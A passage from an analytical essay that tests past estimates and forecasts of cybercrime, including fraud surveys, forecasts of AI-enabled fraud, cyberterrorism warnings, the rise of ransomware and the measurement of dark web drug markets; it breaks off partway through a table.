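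Individual crimes had changed a lot. Payment fraud had more than doubled in value, but payments had grown faster, so a smaller share was lost to fraud. Richard Clayton, one of the team, reported in a talk that July (*Plus Ça Change*, 2019) that global telecoms fraud had fallen from $40bn to $29.2bn, partly because calls had become cheap. Fake antivirus software had almost disappeared, and callers pretending to be technical support had taken its place. The fastest growth was in business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a supplier or a boss and asks for a payment. Losses from it reported to the FBI rose from $226m in 2014 to about $1.3bn in 2018.

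The advice was also still to spend less on measures taken in anticipation of cybercrime, such as antivirus software and firewalls, and more on finding and jailing criminals. Anderson and colleagues had put British police spending on cybercrime in 2012 at about $15m a year, compared with $170m for antivirus software alone. Clayton listed police budgets among the things that had not changed by 2019.

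A reader of Schneier on Security's *The Cost of Cybercrime* objected that losses might be low because people spend so much on defence, just as precautions may have prevented harm from Y2K. Comparing total spending with total losses can't settle this. The relevant test is whether the last million spent on antivirus software prevents more than a million in losses, which neither study measured.

The better argument for policing is that a few people commit much of the crime. If one gang sends a third of all spam, one set of arrests could do what millions of filters do, without charging every internet user. Cleaning infected machines does less because gangs can replace them. In 2012 a specialist would infect another thousand American computers for about $130, or a thousand in Asia for as little as $3. Policing is the cheaper policy, but it may often be unavailable because many of the gangs work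 from countries that won't arrest them. Anderson and colleagues acknowledged that the Russian state had not cooperated enough over spam.

Clayton told his audience that this research "does not really look like science", because researchers get much of their data from companies under confidentiality agreements, so others can't reproduce the results. His own predictions had mixed results. He expected business email compromise to fall in the medium term, once accountants had regained the upper hand, but the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recorded $3bn of it in 2025.

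### One answer worth $10 billion

Some of the biggest estimates came from surveys that asked people what they had lost. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, showed that such estimates can come from just a few answers. If researchers survey 1,000 people and scale the result up to a country of 200 million, each respondent stands for 200,000 people. One person who reports losing $50,000 then adds $10bn to the national total, and one who reports losing $7,500 to a fake bank website adds $1.5bn.

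Reporting mistakes do not cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero. If a victim who lost $500 forgets about it, the national estimate falls by $100m. If the same victim reports $50,000, the estimate rises by $9.9bn, and it would take 99 forgetful victims to offset the exaggeration.

In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) surveyed 4,917 people about identity theft and estimated its cost at $15.6bn. The researchers had excluded two answers, one because it did not describe identity theft and the other because it was inconsistent with the record. Including them would have added $37.3bn, raising the estimate to about $53bn, in line with the FTC's figures of $47bn for 2004 and $54bn for 2008. The apparent fall in 2006 may therefore reflect how carefully researchers checked the answers that year more than any change in identity theft.

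Losses are also very unequal. Florêncio and Herley used a standard formula for such quantities, the Pareto distribution, in which the top fraction *P* of people holds a share *W* of the total:

*W* = *P*^((*α* − 2)/(*α* − 1))

The closer *α* is to 2, the more the total depends on a few people. American wealth has an *α* of about 2.32, so the richest 1% hold a third of it. Among complaints to the FBI, the average loss was $5,580 and the median was $575. When losses are that unequal, the top 1% of victims account for 78% of the money, so in a survey that finds 100 victims, most of the estimate depends on one person's answer.

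Most surveys find few victims. The research firm Javelin surveyed 4,000 people, of whom 4.25% had suffered identity theft, and 1.7% of those, or three people, blamed a fake message or website. Victims may also be more likely to respond. If they are five times as likely as everyone else, the survey will find about five times too many of them. If 1% of people have suffered a crime and another 1% make one up, up to half of the reported cases are false.

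Florêncio and Herley concluded that no faith at all could be placed in the existing surveys. They advised readers to ignore any survey that did not explain its method or publish the median as well as the average. Their colleague Adam Shostack, who had already written that security surveys were too flawed to be evidence, agreed with most of this. But in *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys* (Shostack + Friends, 2011), he tried to make a small exception for some surveys. Anderson and colleagues accepted the criticism but still used one of the averages it called into question. They reached their $320m estimate for phishing, the theft of passwords through fake messages and websites, by multiplying the number of victims by a survey average of $572 each, which they described in a footnote as extremely suspect.

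### Losses that nobody reports

Exaggeration pushes a survey's total up, but a weakness in the sceptics' case is that honest answers from a small sample usually leave the total too low, because the sample will probably miss the few people with enormous losses. For example, a wealth survey of 1,000 people has only a one in ten chance of including anyone from the top 0.01%, who own about 11% of all wealth.

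Surveys are also much better at counting victims than at counting money. Someone who falsely claims to have lost $50,000 adds billions to a total loss but only one person to the number of victims. This makes the most important finding of the victim surveys hard to dismiss. In 2012 Anderson and colleagues noticed that about 2% of respondents to the British Crime Survey had suffered burglary, car theft or similar crimes, while more than twice as many had suffered fraud. The survey did not separate online fraud from the doorstep kind, so they could only suppose that cybercrime had become the typical property crime. By 2019 they considered it established that about half of all property crime was online, by volume and by value. (Their own blog post, Light Blue Touchpaper's *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), shortened this to half of all crime, which is a larger claim.)

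Clayton's talk cited surveys finding that about 10% of Americans had an unauthorised payment taken from an account in 2016, that the UK had 3.5 million frauds a year, similar to the number of thefts, and that 4% of the French population suffered a cybercrime each year. The surveys asked different questions, so the estimate that half of property crime is online is approximate, and it is firmer for the number of crimes than for their value. It still changed the picture of crime, because governments had been reporting a fall when much crime had moved online and was missing from older statistics. Detica had warned of spies stealing companies' secrets, but the harm researchers could document was ordinary fraud against individuals.

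Company losses are the hardest to judge. Anderson and colleagues found no obvious foundation for Detica's espionage figures, which total £16.8bn, and Clayton still saw no compelling evidence in 2019. That is a reason to reject the figures, but it doesn't show that the true losses are small. The sceptics were too confident about extortion. They mocked Detica's £2.2bn estimate as an old salesman's story and thought extortion was hard to get away with because police could trace the payments. Cryptocurrency weakened that argument, and ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, grew enormously after 2019.

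A single attack can also cost as much as some kinds of crime are estimated to cost a whole country. Clayton put the damage from the WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks of 2017 at $1bn to $2bn, but warned about early figures, since the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC first gave its losses from a virus as $255m and later cut them to $84m. An attack that stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in September 2025 cost the company an estimated £1.9bn, according to RUSI's *Rebooting the UK's Cyber Strategy*. The loss is clear from car output, and a Treasury minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime* (2026) cites official statistics in which the fall in production cut Britain's GDP that month by 0.17%.

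The closest successor to Detica's study, the UK government's *Summary of research on the economic impact of cyber attacks* (2025), appeared two months later. In it, the consultancy KPMG estimates that significant attacks cost businesses £14.7bn a year, or 0.5% of GDP. KPMG multiplied an average cost of almost £195,000 per attack by the likelihood of an attack, which implies about 75,000 significant attacks a year. The average came mainly from American data, and "significant" meant any successful attack that cost at least £500. A second firm, Alma Economics, estimated that IP theft costs between £1bn and £8.5bn. Even the top of that range is below Detica's £9.2bn, although the economy had grown a good deal since 2011.

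The officials who published these studies called the estimates indicative and warned readers not to add them together. RUSI, a defence think tank, repeated the £14.7bn without those caveats. The new figures are lower than Detica's and their makers are more open about the method, but they still come from models that multiply uncertain averages by uncertain rates.

Industry estimates of the global cost of cybercrime have not become smaller. Florêncio and Herley collected claims from a period of about two years, ranging from $560m to $1 trillion. In 2020 the antivirus company McAfee and a Washington think tank estimated the cost at more than $1 trillion, 50% higher than in their 2018 study (Dark Reading, 2020). Anderson told MIT Technology Review that many private-sector reports were "basically marketing brochures".

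### Forecasts of AI-enabled fraud

In the best-known forecast of AI-enabled fraud, the consulting firm Deloitte predicted in 2024 that generative AI could help raise fraud losses in the United States from $12.3bn in 2023 to $40bn in 2027. Its researchers scored each of the 26 kinds of fraud that the FBI tracks by how much generative AI might help the criminals, and assigned each a growth rate under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios. They based the scores and rates on past trends and the judgment of Deloitte's own specialists.

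The $40bn figure was Deloitte's aggressive scenario. Its base case was $30bn, according to The Daily Hodl (2024), and its conservative case was about $22bn, according to Biometric Update. The starting figure is close to the $12.5bn that Americans reported losing to internet crime of every kind in 2023, and was not a measure of AI fraud. The Daily Hodl nevertheless described all of it as fraud from generative AI. ScamVerify, which sells scam detection, went further and wrote that global AI-enabled fraud had reached $12.5bn in 2025, crediting two other firms.

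The FBI has since published two more years of data. The table compares its totals, as Equipment Finance News and PPC Land report them, with Deloitte's scenarios, assuming steady growth in each scenario from 2023 to 2027.

| Year | Reported to the FBI | Conservative | Base | Aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $12.5bn | $12.3bn | $12.3bn | $12.3bn |
| 2024 | $16.6bn | $14.2bn | $15.4bn | $16.5bn |
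| 2025 | $20.9bn | $16.5bn | $19.2bn | $22.2bn |
| 2027 | | $22bn | $30bn | $40bn |

Total losses were just above the aggressive scenario in 2024 and between the base and aggressive scenarios in 2025, a good result for a forecast that relied heavily on judgment. But there is little sign that AI caused the rise. In its report for 2025, the FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time. It recorded 22,364 of them, with losses of $893m, about 4% of total losses. Even if none of that fraud had existed in 2023, it would explain only about a ninth of the increase since then.

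The FBI's count could be too low or too high. The bureau said it might be too low, iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports, and a victim fooled by a cloned voice may never find out that it was cloned. It could be too high because $632m of the $893m came from investment scams, and a victim might mention AI only because the swindler was selling shares in a fake AI trading system. But AI fraud would have to be about nine times the FBI's figure to account for the whole increase.

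Other estimators multiply reported losses to account for unreported crime. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) summarises a Consumer Federation of America study that raised the FBI's total for reported losses from $20.9bn to $148.2bn and its AI-related losses to $6.3bn. Both estimates are about 7.1 times the reported sums, so the calculation assumes that victims report AI-enabled fraud as often as any other kind. In 2011 Detica similarly assumed that victims reported one identity theft in 15. Many victims certainly don't report their losses, but if they report large losses more often than small ones, a multiplier based on the number of unreported cases will make the total too high.

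None of these figures measures marginal risk, the losses that AI adds to what criminals would have stolen without it. Reported losses from business email compromise rose by about 55% a year between 2014 and 2018, before criminals had generative AI. Deloitte singled out this kind of fraud as one that AI would make much easier. In its aggressive scenario, AI-enabled email fraud could reach $11.5bn by 2027, up from $2.7bn for email fraud of all kinds in 2022. Steady growth would have meant about $6.4bn in 2025, but the FBI recorded $3bn, so losses would have to almost quadruple in two years to reach $11.5bn.

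## Cyberterrorism warnings and the rise of ransomware

From the 1990s, American officials predicted that terrorists or hostile states would use computers to cut off electricity, derail trains and kill people. They named this event after Japan's 1941 surprise attack on Pearl Harbor. No attack on that scale has happened, but in May 2021 drivers along the US East Coast queued for petrol after criminals seeking a ransom launched a cyberattack on a fuel pipeline.

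### The electronic Pearl Harbor

The technology writer Winn Schwartau was using the phrase "electronic Pearl Harbor" by 1991, partly to promote a novel. In an article reposted by Infowarrior as *Stop saying 'cyber Pearl Harbor'*, a journalist searched a news archive and found no use of the phrase before June 1996, when CIA director John Deutch used it. Officials then took it up. *Cyberterrorism* (Weimann, 2004) and *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (Lawson, 2011) collect many of the predictions that followed.

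| Year | Who | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1994 | Alvin Toffler, futurist | attackers abroad could shut down the whole US banking system |
| 2001 | Yonah Alexander, terrorism researcher | Iraq would attack US companies through a network of over 100 websites |
| 2002 | Charles Schumer, senator | terrorists could shut down air traffic control with thousands of planes in flight |
| 2003 | Tom Ridge, homeland security secretary | terrorists at one computer could cause worldwide havoc or cut off a power grid |
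| 2010 | Richard Clarke and Robert Knake, authors | an attack could wreck all US infrastructure in 15 minutes and kill thousands |

The best-known warning came from Leon Panetta, then secretary of defense, in an October 2012 speech to business executives, *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*. Panetta (2012) said a hostile state or extremist group could derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminate the water of major cities and shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. He said several such attacks at once, combined with a physical one, could amount to a "cyber Pearl Harbor". He acknowledged concern about criminals who steal identities and business secrets, but called the attack by states or extremists "the even greater danger".

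Most of these predictions are about what could happen and have no date, so nobody can prove them wrong. Alexander's is an exception, because he said that Iraq would attack and that only the timing was uncertain. But the US invaded Iraq 15 months later, and three years after his announcement Weimann could find no evidence that the network had existed.

### What the sceptics had to go on

Weimann's main argument was that he had found no case of cyberterrorism by the end of 2004. He used the computer scientist Dorothy Denning's definition, under which cyberterrorism is an unlawful attack on computers that aims to coerce a government or its people for political ends and does enough harm to cause fear. Al Qaeda laptops that American troops recovered in Afghanistan held an electronic model of a dam and information on nuclear plants, but nothing to suggest that the group planned to attack them by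 computer.

He also reported a July 2002 war game called "Digital Pearl Harbor", in which government hackers tried to cripple the country's networks and caused only sporadic damage. Officials concluded that terrorists would need $200m, country-level intelligence and five years of preparation. This was good evidence that terrorists were unlikely to mount such an attack, but it did not rule out an attack by a state, which could easily meet all three requirements.

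Some of Weimann's other evidence was weaker. He cited the security company Symantec, which recorded no cyberterrorist attacks in 2002 but counted only attacks from countries on a US government watch list. He also wrote that an Australian had "attempted" to release sewage in Queensland over the internet in April 2002. The man, Vitek Boden, had succeeded two years earlier, and had done it by radio. Boden had worked for the firm that installed the control system, and he sent it false commands that spilled about 800,000 litres of sewage into parks and rivers. He was an angry insider rather than a terrorist, which supports Weimann's general view of who attacks such systems, but the case also showed that a computer attack could do physical damage.

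Others asked why the idea spread without evidence. Myriam Dunn Cavelty, a political scientist, studied "threat frames", the ready-made interpretations governments use to decide what counts as a threat and how to respond. She traces the American frame to strategy after the Cold War, when planners expected weaker enemies to avoid the US military and attack whatever the country depended on.

Brito and Watkins examined the evidence officials did offer. An influential 2008 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said America was losing a battle in cyberspace and noted that outsiders probed Defense Department computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. Brito and Watkins replied that probing a network is like trying a doorknob to see if the door is locked, and the number of tries does not show that anyone got in. Panetta repeated the report's argument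 in 2012, when the count had reached millions a day.

Lawson assumed, for the sake of argument, that attackers could knock out critical infrastructure, and asked whether society would then collapse. Air-power theorists of the 1920s had expected bombing to paralyse industrial countries because their parts depended on one another, but during the Second World War Britain, Germany and Italy all generated more electricity. Even in Hiroshima, workers cleared the tram lines into the city within a day of the atomic bombing. When a blackout hit 50 million people in the US and Canada in August 2003, New Yorkers directed traffic themselves.

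Past disasters support Lawson's view of panic, but he underestimated the deaths from the 2003 blackout. He wrote that few if any people had died because of it, and cited one estimate of 11. The following year the epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell compared deaths in New York City during the blackout with the normal rate and found about 90 more than expected, mostly from disease. A count of obvious casualties will miss people who die because a lift, a medical device or the air conditioning has stopped, since they do not look like victims of an attack.

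Thomas Rid, a scholar of war, argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012) that an act of war has to be violent, serve as a means to an end, and be political. He found no computer attack that met all three conditions and classified the known ones as sabotage, espionage or subversion. Stone replied in *Cyber War Will Take Place* that war requires force, but force need not kill anyone. The dispute is mainly about the word "war", and even if Rid is right, sabotage could still cut off a country's electricity.

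### Attacks by states

Terrorists have stayed away from computer attacks. Weimann thought that success against terrorist groups might push them towards such attacks, and that a generation raised on computers would find the attacks easier to carry out. But the followers of Islamic State who attacked European cities in the 2010s used guns, knives, trucks and homemade bombs. No terrorist group is known to have killed anyone through a computer network.

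States did carry out cyberattacks, but most analysts attribute the first seriously destructive one to the United States and Israel, not to the countries Americans had been warned about. It used Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010. The worm made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium plant spin at damaging speeds and probably destroyed about 1,000 of them. In August 2012 a virus called Shamoon, which American officials blamed on Iran, made 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company unusable.

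In December 2015 hackers took over the control systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. A year later hackers blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Western governments blamed Russian military intelligence for both attacks. Panetta had been right that a state could turn off the power through a computer, but these blackouts were brief and local, in a country where Russia was already fighting a conventional war.

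The most expensive attack was NotPetya. In June 2017 the same Russian agency hid it in an update to Ukrainian tax software, and it spread within hours to companies around the world. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying was useless because the program could not restore the files. The White House put the damage at about $10bn. Clayton's estimate of $1bn to $2bn for NotPetya and WannaCry together was too low, since Merck, FedEx, Saint-Gobain and Maersk alone reported combined losses of almost $2bn.

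The warnings of mass death by computer are therefore false alarms so far, and the warnings about terrorists are the clearest of them. Panetta's lesser warnings were more accurate. He told the executives to imagine what an attack like Shamoon would do to their own companies, and NotPetya later did similar damage to several of the world's largest. He also said that intruders had got into the control systems of American infrastructure. In 2024 US agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently so that they could disrupt them in a crisis. Such access leaves no harm to count until someone uses it, so the sceptics' best method, counting harm, works poorly on it.

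Lawson and Middleton argue in *Is 'Pearl Harbor' still a valid cyber metaphor?* that the warnings did harm. In their view, officials were so preoccupied with attacks on dams and power plants that they were unprepared when Russia interfered in the 2016 presidential election. The election operation looked nothing like the scenarios, but it is harder to show that officials would have noticed it if they had worried less about dams. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had already told Congress that a "cyber Armageddon" was not the real threat.

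Panetta's ranking shows that the warnings also distracted from crime, which a few sceptics put first. *The Information Society and the Danger of Cyberterrorism* called cybercrime and the economic damage from hackers far more serious than terrorism. Quartz's *The threat of a cyber Pearl Harbor is a red herring* compared the real threat to a mobster collecting protection money, which is close to a description of ransomware.

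### An old idea that did not pay

Locking a victim's files and selling the key is an older idea than most warnings of a digital Pearl Harbor. In 1989 a biologist named Joseph Popp mailed about 20,000 floppy disks to people interested in AIDS research. The disks carried a program that later scrambled the names of the user's files and demanded $189, sent to a post office box in Panama. Popp had used the same key to lock and unlock the files, so specialists could extract it from the program and repair the damage without paying.

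Adam Young and Moti Yung removed that weakness in *Cryptovirology* (1996). They used public-key encryption, in which one key locks the data and a different one unlocks it. The virus carries only the locking key, so studying the virus does not help the victim. It works in three steps:

1. The virus makes up a random key on the victim's machine, encrypts the files with it, and then encrypts that key with the attacker's public key.
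2. The victim sends the encrypted key to the attacker, with payment.
3. The attacker unlocks it with a private key that has never left the attacker's own computer, and sends it back.

Young and Yung built a working version of the attack on a Macintosh, and they foresaw that a virus could hold electronic money hostage. They were right about what was technically possible, but it took 17 years for a criminal gang to make much use of the technique.

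That gang's program, CryptoLocker, appeared in September 2013. The gang spread it through a botnet they already used to rob bank accounts, and charged most victims a few hundred dollars, payable in prepaid vouchers or bitcoin. When the US and its allies shut the operation down in June 2014, the Justice Department cited an estimate that victims had paid more than $27m in the first two months. Security researchers who examined the gang's database later concluded that only about 1.3% of victims had paid, for a total of around $3m.

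WannaCry, in May 2017, earned even less. It spread by itself between Windows computers, using a flaw that the US National Security Agency had discovered and then lost control of. It infected more than 200,000 machines in 150 countries and led English hospitals to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. But its operators, whom the US and Britain identified as North Korean, collected only about $140,000. They had no practical way to tell which victims had paid, and word spread that paying did not bring the files back.

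### What made ransomware profitable

Ransomware changed when gangs stopped charging thousands of strangers a few hundred dollars and began to attack organisations one at a time. Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl, in RUSI's *Beyond the Hype* (2026), put this shift first among six causes of ransomware's growth, because organisations could afford much larger ransoms. In the new attacks, people rather than programs explored a victim's network, chose which data to steal and set a ransom to suit the victim.

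An early example was SamSam, whose operators broke into hospitals, universities and the city government of Atlanta. When the US charged two Iranians in November 2018, prosecutors said the pair had taken about $6m from some 200 victims and caused losses of more than $30m. They had taken an average of about $30,000 per victim, roughly 100 times the ransom that CryptoLocker's operators had demanded from a household.

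Cryptocurrency solved the problem of collecting the money. Florêncio and Herley had argued in 2012 that stealing bank passwords was less lucrative than it looked, since banks can reverse suspicious transfers. Thieves needed "mules" to receive the stolen money and pass it on as cash, and there were never enough of them. Ransomware victims send the money themselves, and nobody can reverse a bitcoin transfer. The thief also doesn't need to find a buyer for the stolen data, because the owner values it most.

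The third change was a division of labour. Developers wrote the ransomware, ran the website for negotiations and rented both to affiliates, who broke into companies and kept most of the proceeds. Specialists broke into networks and sold the access to affiliates. DarkSide, the group behind the attack on Colonial Pipeline, took a share that fell from 25% of small ransoms to 10% of those above $5m. Colonial shut its pipeline, which carries almost half of the East Coast's fuel, for about six days and paid 75 bitcoin, then worth $4.4m. The FBI later recovered 63.7 bitcoin, or 85% of the ransom, which appears to have been the affiliate's share.

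Lyne and MacColl add that gangs built brands, since a victim will pay only if earlier victims got their files back. These brands were fragile. In February 2024 an affiliate of the group ALPHV attacked Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical bills, and the company paid $22m. ALPHV's leaders kept all the money and shut the group down, leaving the affiliate unpaid and still holding the data.

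The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis totals ransom payments by tracing money sent to addresses it has linked to gangs. Its totals were about $220m for 2019, just over $900m for 2020 and a record $1.25bn for 2023, then fell 35% to about $814m in 2024. These are minimum figures, and the company usually raises them as it identifies more addresses.

Ransoms are a small part of the harm. UnitedHealth, which owns Change Healthcare, put the cost of the attack on that company at about $3bn, more than all the ransoms that Chainalysis counted worldwide in the same year. The health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay compared patients already in American hospitals when ransomware struck with similar patients at other times. They estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 people on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, from 2016 to 2021.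 Criminals had attacked the hospitals for money, and the deaths came from delayed treatment.

### Did the economists miss it?

Herley's 2010 argument about targeted attackers seemed to rule out targeted ransomware as a business. Suppose a spammer reaches 10 million people and fools one in 2,000, for a total of 5,000 victims. In the same period, a careful attacker has time for only 100 targets and succeeds with half of them, for a total of 50. The careful attacker's success rate is 1,000 times the spammer's, but each victim must still be worth 100 times as much for the two to earn the same. Few individuals are that rich, and it is hard to tell from outside who they are.

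Herley was right about individuals, whom attackers still rarely target one by one. But large companies fit his exception for visible, concentrated wealth, since they publish their revenue and a few of them hold a great deal of wealth. SamSam's victims were 100 times as valuable, as the example requires. The gangs also avoided the trade-off between scale and targeting. They or their suppliers broke into networks in bulk, with mass emails and automated scans, and did the labor-intensive work only after seeing which victims were rich. Herley's two categories did not cover this combination of a scalable first stage and a targeted second one.

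So the theory could have predicted ransomware, but its users did not apply it that way. Anderson and colleagues had played down extortion in 2012, and in 2019 they still estimated that all new computer crimes, including ransomware, cost tens of cents per citizen a year. The evidence had begun to change by then. The SamSam charges were public, and a gang using a program called Ryuk had been extorting large sums from companies since the previous summer. Within a year of the study, ransom payments had roughly quadrupled.

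The economists' ranking of crimes still holds for the money criminals take, but not for the losses they cause. Even if American victims had paid the entire record ransom total for 2023, the cost would have been less than $4 per American, while payment fraud costs each person tens of dollars a year. But the Change Healthcare attack alone cost about $9 per American. The 2012 study had stressed that new cybercrime does far more damage than it earns criminals, so its reasoning should have made the researchers more worried about extortion.

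Economists therefore missed the rise of ransomware, as did officials like Panetta, who ranked crime below attacks by states and extremists. Cryptographers had foreseen it and described the method in detail. The economists' error was understandable, because they measured what crimes had cost so far, and in early 2019 most of the damage from ransomware was still to come.

### Blocked income or new tools

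Lyne and MacColl argue from this history that criminals are mostly followers who keep using whatever works. Gangs innovate when doing so raises their profits or when better defences have reduced those profits, and rarely just because a new technology has arrived. The ransomware boom of the late 2010s relied on techniques that banking malware had used for nearly a decade, but criminals had changed how they organised and sold their work.

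The best support for the rule came when companies improved their backups. A company that can restore its own files has no reason to buy a decryption key, and in late 2019 a group called Maze began stealing data before encrypting it and threatening to publish it. Other gangs soon copied the tactic.

The rule fits the origin of the ransomware business less well than it fits most changes of method after 2013. The FBI estimated that the botnet run by CryptoLocker's operators had cost bank customers and businesses more than $100m, so they were adding ransomware to a trade that was still thriving. And cryptocurrency, which Lyne and MacColl list among their six causes, was a new technology that opened a source of income. It would be more accurate to say that a new tool matters when it removes whatever is limiting profits, as bitcoin did by making payments easier to collect.

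Lyne and MacColl doubt that AI models that find software flaws will produce many more ransomware victims, because gangs already have more potential victims than they can handle. When the group Cl0p used a single flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit to take data from over a thousand organisations in 2023, it showed signs of struggling to manage them all. Lyne and MacColl also expect gangs to only experiment with AI agents unless existing methods become much less profitable.

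That condition may be closer than they suggest. Coveware, a company that negotiates with ransomware gangs, reported that 85% of its clients paid in early 2019 but only 25% at the end of 2024, and total payments fell by a third in 2024. If falling income makes criminals innovate, the gangs already had a reason to do so. The Cl0p case also suggests that an AI tool would help them more in bargaining with a thousand victims at once than in finding new ones.

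## Drug markets and other crime on the dark web

Ransomware gangs usually publish stolen files on the dark web, the part of the internet that people can reach only through anonymity software. Drug dealers were using it before them, and in February 2011 a site called Silk Road opened where sellers offered cannabis, ecstasy and heroin by post. Over the next few years politicians and journalists warned that police could not control the trade, that visitors could hire killers as easily as buy drugs, and that the hidden web was many times larger than the visible one. Researchers could test these warnings more easily than most because sellers had to advertise to strangers.

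### How strangers trade

Most dark web sites rely on Tor, free software that sends a user's traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers. Tor wraps the traffic in layers of encryption, and each computer can remove only one, so no single computer in the chain can connect the sender with the destination. A website can use a similar chain to hide its location from visitors. Tor's users call such a site a hidden service.

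Anonymity also protects swindlers, since a cheated drug buyer can't go to the police. Silk Road's operator addressed this problem with ideas from eBay and Amazon. Soska and Christin (2015), in *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem*, give the example of Alice buying from Bob. She pays the market's operator in bitcoin. The operator tells Bob to send the package but holds the money in escrow until Alice confirms that it has arrived. The operator settles any dispute. Alice then rates Bob, and his later customers read the rating.

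The operator earns a commission and never handles the drugs, but holds everybody's money and can disappear with it, which users call an exit scam. Ratings also mean that sellers don't remain strangers for long. In *Challenging the techno-politics of anonymity*, Bancroft and Reid (2016) studied people who used these markets and described anonymity as a way of maintaining relationships. A seller with hundreds of good ratings has a reputation to protect, even under a false name.

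### The size of the hidden web

The claim that the dark web is far larger than the ordinary web is false, and comes from confusing the dark web with the deep web. The deep web is everything that search engines do not list, such as email inboxes, bank accounts and library databases. In 2001 Michael Bergman, of the search company BrightPlanet, estimated that it held 400 to 550 times as much material as the ordinary web. Reporters later applied numbers like these to the dark web, often beside a drawing of an iceberg. Tor's developers put the number of hidden services at about 35,000 in 2016, when the ordinary web had hundreds of millions of sites.

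Official figures still confuse dark web sales with criminal use of cryptocurrency in general. *What is the dark web?*, a page from the UN drugs office (UNODC), puts drug sales at about 1.6% of all criminal sales on the dark web in 2025. This implies a total of roughly $156bn, with sanctions evasion the largest item. That total is close to Chainalysis's estimate for all criminal use of cryptocurrency that year, and most of that money never passes through a Tor site.

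It is harder to say how much of the dark web is criminal. For *Cryptopolitik and the Darknet*, Moore and Rid (2016) used a program that followed links between hidden services and sorted the sites by subject. It reached 5,205 live sites, of which 2,723 had enough text to sort. Of those, 57% were illicit, dealing mostly in drugs, illegal finance and extreme pornography.

Critics objected at once. A reader of Schneier on Security (2016) called the sample limited and unrepresentative. In *Fwd*, a post to a Tor mailing list, Ungothep (2016) complained that the addresses came from public indexes and that the scheme had ten illicit categories and one licit one. The choice of addresses is the more serious problem, because public indexes will include a shop that wants customers but not a site that a few people use to pass documents to one another. The number of categories matters little, since a site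 that sells cocaine is illicit under any scheme.

The share also depends on which sites are counted. Moore and Rid's 57% comes to about 1,550 sites, or 30% of the live sites their program reached. Europol's *IOCTA 2016* (2016), the EU police agency's yearly assessment of online crime, also reported a share of almost 30%, so the seemingly conflicting findings may describe the same sites.

The number of sites is a poor measure of how many people use them. In 2014 Gareth Owen and Nick Savage, of the University of Portsmouth, ran some of the computers that direct Tor users to hidden services. They found that about 2% of the sites hosted child abuse material but received more than 80% of the visits. They warned that police and automated programs might account for some of those visits. Later cases suggest that the audience for this material is large. When European police closed the site Kidflix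 in March 2025, about 1.8 million users had logged on to it in three years.

### Counting drug sales

Soon after Silk Road opened, Senator Charles Schumer, who had warned in 2002 about terrorists and air traffic control, called it the "most brazen attempt to peddle drugs online" and wanted the authorities to close it. The site's operator also portrayed it as powerful, telling Forbes in August 2013 that Silk Road and its customers had won the war on drugs.

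Christin (2012), in *Traveling the Silk Road*, measured sales on the Silk Road marketplace using a program that copied its listings daily for almost six months in 2012. Buyers had to rate their orders, so he counted each rating as one sale at the listed price. Sales came to about $1.22m a month, and the number of sellers rose from 220 to 564 over the period.

Soska and Christin then applied the method to the markets that followed, making 1,908 copies of 35 of them in all and analysing 16 in detail. A single copy always misses pages because the sites are slow and often offline, so they estimated how much was missing the way biologists count fish in a lake. If one copy contains *M* ratings and a later copy contains *n* ratings from the same period, of which *m* also appear in the first, the total is about *n* × *M* / *m*. With 1,000 ratings in the first copy, 1,200 in the second and 800 in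 both, the total would be about 1,500.

Listed prices can also mislead. A seller who runs out of stock may keep the listing to preserve its good ratings and raise the price to millions of dollars so that nobody orders. One such price could greatly inflate an estimate of total sales, so Soska and Christin discarded every price above $10,000 and any that was far from the listing's median. They estimated that Silk Road was selling about $300,000 worth of goods a day in early 2013. Its successors generally sold a combined $300,000 to $500,000 a day, with a peak of $650,000.

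The trial of Silk Road's operator, Ross Ulbricht, in January 2015 gave researchers a rare chance to check such estimates. The commissions in his ledger, projected over a year, came to about $1.2m, close to Christin's estimate of $1.1m. The sales figure in a chat log for March 2012 fits less well, at $475,000 a week, about 70% above Christin's average. Prosecutors said in October 2013 that the site had sold $1.2bn worth of goods, but they had converted old bitcoin payments at that autumn's much higher price. By the trial they had cut the total to $214m.

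Some popular measures of market growth were misleading. CoinDesk's *Dark Markets Grow Bigger and Bolder in Year Since Silk Road Bust* reported a study that judged growth by the number of drug listings. On one large market, Evolution, sales per listing fell from $85 a day to $19 over about two months in 2014 as new sellers arrived, so the number of listings could rise sharply with little change in total sales.

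Silk Road seems to have supplied drug dealers as well as the users most people assumed were its customers. Aldridge and Décary-Hétu (2014), in *Not an 'eBay for Drugs'*, copied about 12,000 listings in September 2013 and found that 31–45% of the revenue came from sales in quantities that suited dealers buying stock. With a cutoff of $1,000 per listing, the share falls to about a quarter. They put total sales at $89.7m a year, six times the level of mid-2012, and called Silk Road a transformative criminal innovation. Soska and Christin concluded more modestly that the markets competed mainly with street dealers. About 70% of their sellers never sold more than $1,000 worth of goods, while the top 1% took just over half of all revenue. The two findings are compatible, since a street dealer who buys $1,000 worth of ecstasy to resell counts as a trade customer but still operates on a small scale.

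### A small share of the drug trade

Later totals are much larger, partly because researchers now trace payments on the blockchain, the public record of cryptocurrency transactions, instead of counting ratings.

| Period | Markets covered | Sales per year | Counted from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| first half of 2012 | Silk Road | about $15m | ratings |
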